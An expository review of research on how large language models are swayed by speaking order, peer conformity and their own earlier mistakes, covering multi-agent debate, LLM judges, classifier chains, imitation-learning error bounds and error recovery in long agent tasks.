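In one debate, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly alone. The question was what determines the standard dimensions of a key, a small metal part that locks a wheel to a shaft. Alone, the model chose the diameter of the shaft, which is correct. In the debate, it spoke after two copies of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had both chosen the thickness of the key. It gave the same answer with a similar reason, and all three agents kept that answer through the final round.

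This seems to contradict the model of loan reviewers, in which the best-informed person should not go first, but that model assumes that reviewers have independent evidence and weigh it correctly. Here the second weak agent is a copy of the first, so its agreement adds little evidence. The strong agent is not told in its prompt that it is the stronger model or that the other two are copies of each other.

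Xu and colleagues call their result a first-speaker bias, but they compared only two orders. When the strong agent spoke last, it usually faced two agents that already agreed. When it spoke first, the next agent faced only one earlier answer. The disadvantage of speaking last may therefore come partly from being outnumbered. Putting the strong agent in the middle would help separate the effect of being outnumbered from a first-speaker bias.

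Speaking last was less of a disadvantage when the strong model was much better than the weak one. Their accuracy when working alone differed by 21 points on average, and each further point of difference reduced the influence lost by speaking last by about 0.4 points.

### A less agreeable strong agent

Xu and colleagues then kept the strong agent last and tried to restore its influence with a personality prompt. They told low-agreeableness agents to challenge flaws in others' reasoning and resist changing their answers without strong counter-evidence, and high-agreeableness agents to accommodate others and favour compromise.

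| Setting | Strong agent's influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong last, no personality prompt | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Strong agent less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Strong agent more agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Weak agents less agreeable | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Weak agents more agreeable | 62.6% | 66.4% |
| Strong agent less and weak agents more agreeable | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| Strong first, no personality prompt | 79.8% | 68.8% |

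In the debate about the key, the less agreeable strong agent kept its correct answer, and both weak agents adopted it in the second round.

Making the weak agents more agreeable as well gave the strong agent more influence but lowered accuracy by almost a point. Xu and colleagues conclude that the weak agents contribute useful information. They also point out that the debates beat the strong model alone, which scored 62.3%. However, the strong agent answers four times in a debate and only once alone, so some of that gain may come from the extra attempts.

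Letting the strong agent speak first gave slightly more accurate results than making it stubborn. For either remedy, the developer needs to know which model is stronger, because making weak agents stubborn worsened the results.

### When later views weigh more

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found an advantage for views that came last. All the agents first wrote their answers independently. Each agent then read a list of the collected answers and revised its own. The researchers changed the order of the list without changing the answers in it.

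Putting the correct answers last improved accuracy by 22.8 points for a small Qwen model on both logical deduction and geometric shapes, and by 3 to 4 points for GPT-4o-mini. One sentence in the paper attributes the gain to the opposite order, but the paper's charts and conclusions support putting the correct answers last. In another test, half as many agents could reverse a debate's outcome under ideal conditions.

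The two results are compatible because they concern different processes. In a sequential debate, the first speaker affects what the others write. If the next two agents copy its answer, a reader that favours the latest text will still favour the first speaker's answer. In a list of finished answers, an early answer can't change the later ones, so the order affects only the reader.

Order effects don't always favour the last item. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) showed GPT-4o-mini a list of agents that agreed or disagreed with its original answer. The model changed its answer more often when the disagreeing agents came first.

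A real debate transcript combines both processes. Xu and colleagues did not shuffle their transcripts, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

### Position bias in model judges

Position effects are easiest to isolate when a language model judges which of two finished answers is better. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs of summaries each, in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the summaries reversed between 24% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

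The direction of the bias varies too. In *BayesJudge* (2026), 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts depended on the order in which it saw the summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these, and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary, by 273 cases to 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore can't correct a judge with a fixed adjustment taken from another task.

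*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges using

position bias = |P(the answer in the first position wins) − 0.5|

The values ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, meaning one position won about 69% of the Qwen model's comparisons. Frontier and reasoning models generally had less bias, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 still had values of at least 0.05. Because this measure is an average, it can hide order effects. It is zero whenever a judge's reversals favour both positions equally often.

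### Easier to mislead or to correct?

Conformity experiments remove the debate and control exactly what a model receives from its peers. An early example, *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found that every model tested followed majorities to some extent, and did so more when it was uncertain.

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) asked whether conformity helps or harms accuracy. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions privately. Each then saw answers attributed to six peers and answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

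When all six peers agreed on the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, compared with 15.6% in the baseline. When all six gave the correct answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7% in the baseline. These figures are averages, and individual models differed widely. When the peers were unanimously wrong, Qwen abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers, while Gemma abandoned 18.4%.

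The baseline makes misleading a model look easier relative to correcting it. The correct answer already leads each alternative by three votes to one in the baseline, so unanimous correct peers only strengthen that lead, while unanimous wrong peers reverse it. Comparing the two unanimous conditions directly gives a smaller gap, 62.9% against 51.5%. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder.

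In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) found the opposite pattern in 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's private answer with its answer after four peers had all given the same wrong or correct answer.

| Questions | Correct answers lost to wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by right peers |
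|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 25% | 60% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 59% | 70% |
| SimpleQA (recall of facts) | 82% | 94% |

Models are therefore not always easier to mislead than to correct. On SimpleQA, where they could rarely check an answer themselves, they accepted most of their peers' answers, whether right or wrong.

Wrong peers can also lead agents that made different errors to settle on the same one. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, 56.8% of answers that were already wrong changed to the wrong answer that all the peers gave. Once most of the agents share an error, a majority vote can't remove it.

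### What makes a peer persuasive

Models conform more when more peers give the same wrong answer. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests on MMLU, a model changed 11.2% of its correct answers to match one wrong peer and 22.8% to match four. The rate fell to 18.6% when the four expressed great certainty and rose to 24.9% when they added a one-line reason. It fell to 15.3% when one peer in an otherwise wrong group gave the correct answer, but a dissenter who proposed a second wrong answer helped little.

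The plausibility of a peer's answer also affects conformity. In a study by Cho and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer 48% of the time when a single peer suggested the answer it ranked second most likely, and 29% of the time when the peer suggested the answer it ranked least likely. The plausible suggestions reduced accuracy on factual questions from 49% to 45%.

A job title can make an agent more persuasive to other agents without adding evidence. Qu and colleagues labelled some peers with roles such as "research director" and had them all support one answer while the unlabelled peers supported another. As the number of labelled peers rose from one to five, the rate at which models switched to the labelled peers' answer rose by about 30 percentage points when that answer was right and 28 when it was wrong.

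In Qu and colleagues' study, models changed 25.3% of their answers even when all six peers said they were unsure and offered no alternative. This condition helps separate the influence of peers from the variation that comes from answering a second time, as repeated runs do in a test of order effects.

### Who hears whom

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, varied both how many peers an agent heard and how much weight they received. Seven agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had reviewed. In each round, every agent gave a label y (1 for "false", 0 for "true") and a confidence p. The program then updated each agent's label using the score

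[αpy + (1 − α) Σ pⱼyⱼ] / [αp + (1 − α) Σ pⱼ]

The sums cover the agent's neighbours, and α controls how much weight its own label gets. A score of at least 0.5 gives the label "false". With six equally confident neighbours, four who disagree can overturn an agent's label when α is 0.5, but it takes five when α is 0.75.

With seven GPT-4o agents that all read each other's reports, accuracy was 74% at α = 0, 85% at α = 0.75 and 80% at α = 1. The agents still read these reports at α = 1, so even this setting was not fully independent. An α of 0.75 was usually best across the three models tested. Han and colleagues say only that standard errors were below 0.09, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

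More connections made the groups agree faster. At α = 0.75, the GPT-4o agents needed an average of 5.1 rounds with two neighbours each and 3.4 with six. Average accuracy rose from 79% to 85%. But more connections and less weight on an agent's own label produced more high-confidence wrong verdicts, which Han and colleagues call "wrong-but-sure" cascades.

In a centralised version, six agents reported to a hub that made the final decision. The hub agreed more often with agents that used the same model. A GPT-3.5 hub, for example, agreed with 81% of the labels from GPT-3.5 agents and 69% of those from GPT-4o agents. Han and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards familiar reasoning, but two copies of a model would tend to agree even if neither read the other's answer.

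### Why Bayesian agents herd in finite time

Some herding would occur even if the agents weighed evidence perfectly. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) studied agents with two parts. A language model turns a text, such as a product review, into a simple observation. A Bayesian program combines that observation with earlier agents' decisions and chooses the best action. They proved that a sequence of such agents forms an information cascade after a finite number of decisions.

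A Bayesian observer who sees only the agents' decisions can use them to estimate the probability that a product is good. The observer can't expect the next decision to raise or lower this estimate on average, because any predictable change should already be part of it. Such a sequence of estimates is called a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must eventually settle.

If the observations are bounded, like the loan reviewers' signals, none can change an agent's decision once the estimate is close enough to 0 or 1. If decisions still depended on the observations at an estimate in between, they would keep moving the estimate noticeably, so it could not settle there. The decisions must therefore stop depending on the observations, which is an information cascade.

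The theorem still holds if the agents share a finite number of private observations. Jain and Krishnamurthy also designed rules to delay herding, either through a central controller or incentives for independent agents. Under certain assumptions, the best rule switches at a threshold between sharing observations, which improves the estimate, and keeping them private.

Under the theorem, herding starts at a finite point, but that point may come late, and the resulting herd may be right. The proof also relies on the separate Bayesian program. Kawada and Kellis found that ordinary debate agents combine evidence less consistently, so these agents may herd earlier or later than the theorem suggests.

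### Predicting a network from one agent

Researchers can test a language-model agent thousands of times under controlled conditions, which is impractical with a person. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, used this to predict how far a social media post would spread among 1,000 agents running a small Mistral model. They measured

f(m, k) = the probability that an agent shares a post when m of the k accounts it follows have shared it

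The researchers asked the model 200 times for each combination of post, m and k, and used the results to predict how posts would spread without running the full network. The predictions, including the number of initial sharers needed for a post to reach most agents, closely matched full simulations on three networks.

The predictions failed when they used only m/k, the fraction of contacts who had shared a post. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the probability ranged from 20% to 94%, depending on the post. A test with three reviewers may therefore poorly predict how an agent will respond to thirty, even if the same fraction approve.

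A post's content mattered most when agents had few contacts. If one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post supporting gun rights, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the three other posts. On a sparse network, the gun-rights post spread from about 1.6% of agents to 73%.

The simulated agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two counts, which makes the match less surprising. Agents in a debate also read each other's reasons and their own earlier answers, so a developer would need to measure how they respond to many more kinds of input.

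### Do stronger models conform less?

Models that are better at a task generally conform less on it. Among Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models, those with higher accuracy on MMLU followed wrong peers less often (a correlation of −0.64), but the number of active parameters made no difference. Conformity was also lower on subjects with higher average accuracy (a correlation of −0.92 across the 57 MMLU subjects). More capable models followed the crowd less in the Music Lab replication as well.

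Part of this relationship comes from lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at correct answers that a model had kept when one peer disagreed. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

Newer or larger models do not always conform less. When a peer suggested the second most likely answer, Cho and colleagues found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 all changed their answers about 45% of the time, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini did so 33% of the time. None of these conformity experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. Those models should resist wrong peers on questions they can now answer reliably, but they may still conform on questions at the limit of their ability.

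### Private answers before discussion

One remedy is to collect every agent's answer before any of them sees the others'. This preserves evidence that a sequential debate can lose, such as the strong agent's correct answer about the key, but it doesn't prevent conformity if the agents can then revise their answers. In all three conformity experiments whose results are detailed above, the models answered privately first and still followed their peers.

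Cho and colleagues also had five GPT-4o-mini agents answer 500 difficult MMLU-Pro questions privately, then revise after reading each other's answers. They counted a group as right only if all five agents gave the correct answer. Dividing the share of groups that were right by the share that were unanimous shows how often unanimous groups were right.

| Condition | All five agree | All five are right | Right when all agree |
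|---|---|---|---|
| Private answers | 13% | 4% | about 31% |
| Private answers with step-by-step reasoning | 28% | 23% | about 82% |
| After reading each other, random format | 56% | 18% | about 32% |
| After reading each other, most persuasive format | 54% | 29% | about 54% |

Agents agreed four times as often when they read each other's answers, but their agreement was hardly more reliable. Agreement was most reliable when the agents had reasoned separately. The most persuasive format, which included reasons and listed disagreeing agents first, produced unanimous correct answers most often. The scoring counts every split group as wrong, so it does not show how often a majority vote on the private answers would have been right.

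Telling agents to resist their peers has a cost. Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompts that asked for an immediate answer, and on MMLU all five made models less willing to accept correct answers from peers. A reflection prompt helped models keep 7.9 points more of their correct answers but reduced corrections by 15.3 points. Its net effect on accuracy, in points, is

7.9 × (share of cases where the model is right and its peers are wrong) − 15.3 × (share where the model is wrong and its peers are right)

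The prompt therefore improves accuracy only if the first situation is about twice as common as the second.

Step-by-step reasoning helped when a model could work out the answer. In mathematics and physical science subjects, it helped Hussain and Nielbo's models keep 7.2 percentage points more of their correct answers and accept 9.6 points more corrections. It made no significant difference in subjects that depended on recall. These models could see their peers' answers while they reasoned. When Qu and colleagues had models reason privately first, the share of correct answers the models abandoned when their peers were unanimously wrong fell from 63.9% to 36.5%, but the models also accepted fewer corrections.

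Developers who collect private answers also need a sensible way to combine them. In Xu and colleagues' teams, the two weak copies would usually have outvoted the strong model in a simple vote on private answers. Accuracy would have been close to the weak models' average of 41%, far below the 66% that the debates reached even when the strong agent spoke last. Before counting votes, developers need to know how accurate each agent is and how often the agents make the same mistakes.

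## A model that reads its own earlier mistakes

A model working alone can also be influenced by earlier answers, because it reads its own output. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Likewise, an agent's record of earlier tool calls becomes part of the prompt for the next call.

In ordinary training, a model learns to predict the next word of a text that a person wrote, or the next action of an expert, from a correct history. When it runs, the history consists of its own earlier outputs, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A model trained only on correct histories has not learned how to continue from a wrong one.

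### Predicting several labels in turn

Classifier chains, an older method for giving one item several labels, are a simple example of the problem. If a news site uses a chain to tag an article, the chain predicts the tags one at a time, and each classifier receives the article plus the tags predicted so far.

The method relies on the product rule of probability. For an article x and three labels,

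P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

The rule is exact in any order. But *Classifier Chains* (Read, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2019) points out that the order is irrelevant in practice only if the program uses the true probabilities and compares every combination of labels. Twenty yes-or-no labels have more than a million combinations, so the standard program works greedily, fixing the more probable value of the first label before moving to the next.

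Greedy choice can make the order matter even when every probability is correct. Suppose these are the true probabilities for one article:

| | Elections: yes | Elections: no |
|---|---|---|
| Economy: yes | 30% | 25% |
| Economy: no | 5% | 40% |

If the program starts with "economy", it chooses yes, which has a 55% probability. It then adds "elections", because having both tags (30%) is more likely than having "economy" alone (25%). If the program starts with "elections", it chooses no, which has a 65% probability. It then rejects "economy" as well, because having neither tag (40%) is more likely than having "economy" alone (25%). Having neither tag is the most probable combination, but the program finds it only when it starts with "elections".

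Learned probabilities make the order matter more. Each order needs its own set of classifiers, whose estimates need not agree. Some orders also make a label easier to learn. Take two switches and the label "exactly one is on". A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, can't learn this label from the switches alone. It can if an earlier classifier has already predicted "at least one is on", because

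2 × (at least one is on) − (first switch) − (second switch)

is 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. The chain therefore has a reason to predict "at least one" first.

Read and colleagues show scores for 45 of the 720 possible label orders on a test set with six labels, and the scores vary visibly. One early remedy was to train several chains in random orders and combine their predictions.

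### Clean training, noisy running

Each classifier in a chain trains on the true values of the earlier labels but must use predicted values when it runs. Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier (2019) studied how this mismatch harms predictions in *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification*. If each label is wrong independently with probability ε, the classifier in position j receives error-free input with probability (1 − ε)^(j − 1). At a 10% error rate, the tenth classifier has a 39% chance of receiving error-free input. The real chance may be lower, since a wrong input makes the next error more likely.

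One experiment compared the error at each position in a classifier chain with the error of classifiers that ignored the other labels, using 500 random label orders on each of three data sets. On two data sets, the chain did worse almost from the start, and its disadvantage grew with position. On the third, it did better in the first positions and worse later. Because the orders were random, each position held a mix of easy and hard labels, so the difficulty of particular labels can't explain the trend.

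Related labels make a chain useful but also vulnerable to errors in earlier labels. A classifier that has learned to ignore the other labels is unaffected when they are wrong. In artificial data with closely related labels, chains beat independent classifiers only up to about 15 labels. With weakly related labels, chains already did worse at five.

Senge and colleagues' main remedy, nested stacking, trains each classifier with the earlier classifiers' predictions as inputs instead of the true labels. The classifier then learns how much weight to give the kind of inputs it will receive at prediction time.

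### The quadratic bound

The same mismatch can do more harm when a mistake changes the situation as well as the record. Suppose a program learns to drive by copying a person, and it picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the person reached. One mistake may take the car to the edge of the road, where the person never drove and the program has no examples to copy. In the worst case, every later action is wrong too.

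A first mistake at step 1 of T then costs T steps, a first mistake at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. If mistakes are equally likely at every step,

expected mistakes ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1) / 2

With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, the limit is about 5 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not spread. It is worse if the same average error rate is concentrated at the start. If all the mistakes happen at step 1, its error rate is Tε and each mistake costs T steps, which gives T²ε. This is the general bound from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*:

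cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

Here each step costs at most 1. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the possible extra cost.

Real tasks can come close to this growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a formula by Kääriäinen that fits, for example, a model tracking whether a light is on or off. At each step, the model reads its previous answer and a new event, such as "someone pressed the switch". If its previous answer was wrong, handling the event correctly gives another wrong answer, and only a second error puts it right. So

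P(wrong at step t) = [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ] / 2

A model with a 1% error rate on correct inputs would make about 29 mistakes in 100 steps instead of one. The number of mistakes grows quadratically only at first, and in a very long sequence the model is wrong half the time.

### Learning from corrected runs

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), gives the learner examples of what to do after its own mistakes:

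1. Train a program on the expert's runs.
2. Let the program act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again and repeat.

The program that drifts to the edge of the road now gets an example of steering back. Suppose its error rate is ε in the situations that it reaches itself, and that one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

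cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + uTε

The proof compares a run by the expert with a run by the learner by handing the learner one more step at a time. Each extra step adds at most u, and only when the learner disagrees with the expert.

If the expert can steer back within three steps, u is about 3. With T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the bound is then 0.3 mistakes. If the expert can't recover, as when the car has gone off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again. Corrected runs therefore help most when mistakes are reversible. But the two values of ε aren't directly comparable, because the situations the learner gets into may be harder than the expert's.

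### When the penalty disappears

The quadratic bound suggested that copying recorded examples was a poor method for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the cost need not grow with length at all under these conditions:

- Training uses logarithmic loss, which is −log of the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action.
- The rules that the learner could adopt include the expert's own.
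- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, instead of a separate rule for each one.
- The total reward for a run stays between 0 and a fixed R, however long the run is.

If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's expected shortfall is then at most of order R × log N / n, where N is the number of possible rules and n is the number of recorded runs. The number of steps doesn't appear in this bound because logarithmic loss limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run to about log N / n, and a departure adds at most R to the shortfall.

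This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell. If the chance of a departure per run is fixed, the error rate per step, the ε in T²ε, must shrink as runs get longer. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the shortfall grows in proportion to T. But it can grow with T² if there is a separate rule for every step, or if the expert's actions are partly random and mistakes aren't recoverable.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The shortfall stayed about the same, or fell slightly, as the runs got longer. In small text-generation experiments, the shortfall was also largely independent of length, though the results were less clear.

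A language model probably can't match the process that produced its training text exactly, so the second condition fails to some extent and errors can again grow with length. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that this growth is avoidable in principle, but that there is a limit to how much any efficient training method can reduce it. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) adds that standard training can amplify a model's unavoidable errors even when the histories in training match those at run time.

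### Planting errors in the history

A model's success rate on long tasks could fall because its earlier mistakes cause later ones or because the text it has to read gets longer, so the fall alone doesn't show the cause. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separated these effects by editing the model's history.

Their task needed no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned many common words numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model in the main test, which had 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error when it answered directly.

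Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories in which they controlled the share of wrong totals. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

When the history was fully correct, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is the effect of length alone. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors planted in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but planted errors still made them less accurate. A likely reason is that language models are trained to produce plausible continuations, and a text full of mistakes plausibly continues with more mistakes.

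Qwen3 models that wrote out their thinking were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the answer right rather than to continue the pattern. It may also have helped that the program deleted their earlier reasoning after each turn and that their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier mistakes.

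Showing the model only its most recent turns also helped, but this works only when the latest total is all it needs, and it can't repair a total that is already wrong. Asking the models to recheck the whole history at every turn helped the Gemma3 models early on, but they ran out of room in the prompt sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new errors while rechecking.

Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic tasks, where it is often unclear which step was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs that another group had annotated and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They found this pattern in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures are at best weak evidence of self-conditioning, because an agent can also repeat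 a mistake when it doesn't know what else to do.

### Wrong turns in conversation

Something similar happens when a user gives instructions a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated such conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received all the information in one message. Their best results fell only a little, but they became much less consistent. Once a model made a mistake, it usually did not recover.

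This experiment did not plant errors, so it can't show how much of the drop came from models reading their own earlier answers. A model that answers before it has all the details must guess what the user wants, and may then keep building on the guess. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the main cause is this gap between what the user means and what the model assumes, not a lack of ability.

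A training experiment supports the view that models have this ability. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used a model that had the full instructions to teach a copy of itself that received them in pieces. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Like DAgger, the method trains the model in the kind of situation it will face. Chen and colleagues note that in 2026 even frontier models still performed worse when instructions arrived in pieces.

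### Grading many items in one prompt

To save money, people often put many unrelated items in one prompt and ask for a verdict on each. By the time the model grades the twelfth item, it has read the other texts and its first eleven verdicts.

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters grade 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. On two tasks, judging harmful comments and marking short answers, regrouping the same items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions. This was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than trivial changes, such as rewording the instruction. With four larger models (14 to 32 billion parameters), regrouping changed 6% to 15% of decisions.

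To test the influence of earlier verdicts directly, Xie and Alanwar edited only those verdicts partway through a batch. Substituting verdicts from another batch changed 7% to 23% of later decisions. Replacing the other items' texts changed 9% to 26%, so the model's own verdicts were only part of the cause. Reordering the other items changed 4% of decisions on the first item in a batch, which has no earlier verdicts to follow, and roughly 10% to 12% of decisions at the later positions they examined.

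Small shifts in a model's scores can change many decisions because many items are close to the pass mark. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the pass mark is at the median, and the batch accounts for a share D of the variation in scores, then

share of decisions that change = arccos(1 − D) / π

4.5% of decisions change when D is 1%, and 14.4% change when D is 10%. On the easier task of judging star ratings, where few items were in doubt, new batches changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions.

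Average quality hardly changed. A standard measure of agreement between the verdicts and human labels moved by −0.033 to +0.010, where 1 is perfect agreement. Similarly, *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) found, according to Xie and Alanwar's summary, that batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% and accuracy by less than 2 points. Batching may be fine for estimating the share of hostile posts in a large sample, but it is harder to defend in grading, when a student's mark depends on who else is in the batch.

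Shuffling the batch and taking a majority vote helps only partly. After votes over nine orders, 52% to 60% of the changes in verdict between batches remained. Batching also shifts verdicts in a consistent direction. Even the majority verdict from 15 random batches differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items separately and storing the shared instructions so that the model doesn't have to reprocess them each time.

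A single answer about many items can also depend on their order because the model may not examine them all. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* asked models for the most common label among 2,000 items. In 72% of the 222 wrong answers whose reasoning the researchers read, the model mostly discussed items from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200.

### A wrong identifier

An early mistake can ruin a task even if it doesn't make the model any more likely to err again. Suppose a customer named Maria Santos asks a support agent to refund her latest order. The agent searches for her name, finds two customers and copies the wrong one's number, 48213 instead of 48231. It then makes three more calls:

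1. It looks up the latest order for customer 48213 and gets an order for a coat.
2. It refunds the coat.
3. It sends a confirmation to the email address on account 48213.

Every call succeeds, but the wrong person gets the money. If the agent checks whether the coat belongs to customer 48213, the check passes, because the order and the account both came from the same wrong number. A check against information from outside this chain, such as the delivery address in Maria's message, would catch the error.

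A more obvious mistake would have done less harm. If the agent had copied a number that belonged to nobody, the next call would have returned an error, and the agent could have searched again. How often an agent recovers therefore depends on its tools as well as on the model. It also depends on when the agent discovers the mistake, since it can search again before issuing the refund but may not be able to get the money back afterwards.

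### Do long tasks have to fail?

If each step has a 5% chance of error and no error is ever corrected, the chance of success falls towards zero as the task gets longer. The result changes if the agent can recover. Suppose an agent that is on track goes wrong with probability e = 0.05 at each step, and one that is off track recovers with probability r = 0.2. Then

P(on track at step t + 1) = 0.95 × P(on track at step t) + 0.2 × P(off track at step t)

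This settles where as many runs go wrong as recover:

r / (r + e) = 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8

On average, the agent stays on track for 20 steps and then off track for five, so it is on track 80% of the time. If it starts on track, its chance of being on track after t steps is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75ᵗ. This chance falls to 81% after ten steps but never drops below 80%. The table shows other recovery rates with the same 5% error rate.

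| Recovery rate per step | On track after 20 steps | On track after 100 steps | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 1% | 41% | 17% | 17% |
| 5% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

A long task can therefore succeed even though any step can go wrong. But the model assumes that every mistake is reversible and that past mistakes don't make new ones more likely. Self-conditioning would raise the error rate or lower the recovery rate as mistakes build up.

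Irreversible mistakes change the long-run result because they make the agent's chance of being on track keep falling toward zero. Suppose one mistake in ten can't be undone, like the refund, and the agent recovers from the others at the same 20% rate. Its chance of being on track is then about 54% after 100 steps and 11% after 500. After the first few steps, the chance halves about every 170 steps, compared with every 13.5 steps if the agent never recovered. Recovery lets the agent handle much longer tasks, but irreversible mistakes still limit their length.

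### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

In the half-life model, the risk of failure, or hazard, is constant, so the chance of success halves at regular intervals. Ord derived from this that an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes, because log 0.8 / log 0.5 is about one third.

Ord has since withdrawn his claim that the hazard is constant. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord concluded in February 2026 that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the data behind this conclusion, a curve of success rates against task length, can't establish it.

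Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours, with a constant hazard within each task. The success rate is 72% on tasks that take one hour, so 28% of runs appear to fail in the first hour. It is 25.0% on tasks that take ten hours and 23.4% on tasks that take 11, so only 7% of the runs that survive ten hours appear to fail in the eleventh. This apparent decline in hazard comes entirely from mixing the two kinds of task, because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on the easier kind.

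Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish between these explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, two independent runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task is to succeed. This holds for any mix of difficulties, provided the mix is the same at each length. If both one-hour runs succeed more often than the single two-hour run does, the hazard rises with length.

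Zhao applied this idea to two sets of runs published by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. None of the main analyses found a declining hazard. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five frontier models in the older data and for three of the five that he could test in the newer data. The newer result disappeared for every frontier model when he used only tasks that people had been timed on.

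Even a rising hazard might not mean that agents get worse as they work, because long tasks could be harder from the first step. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which the first 24 steps were identical whether the task had 24 steps or 48. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, got all 24 shared steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did tasks of 48 and 96 steps, and its accuracy on the shared steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer task.

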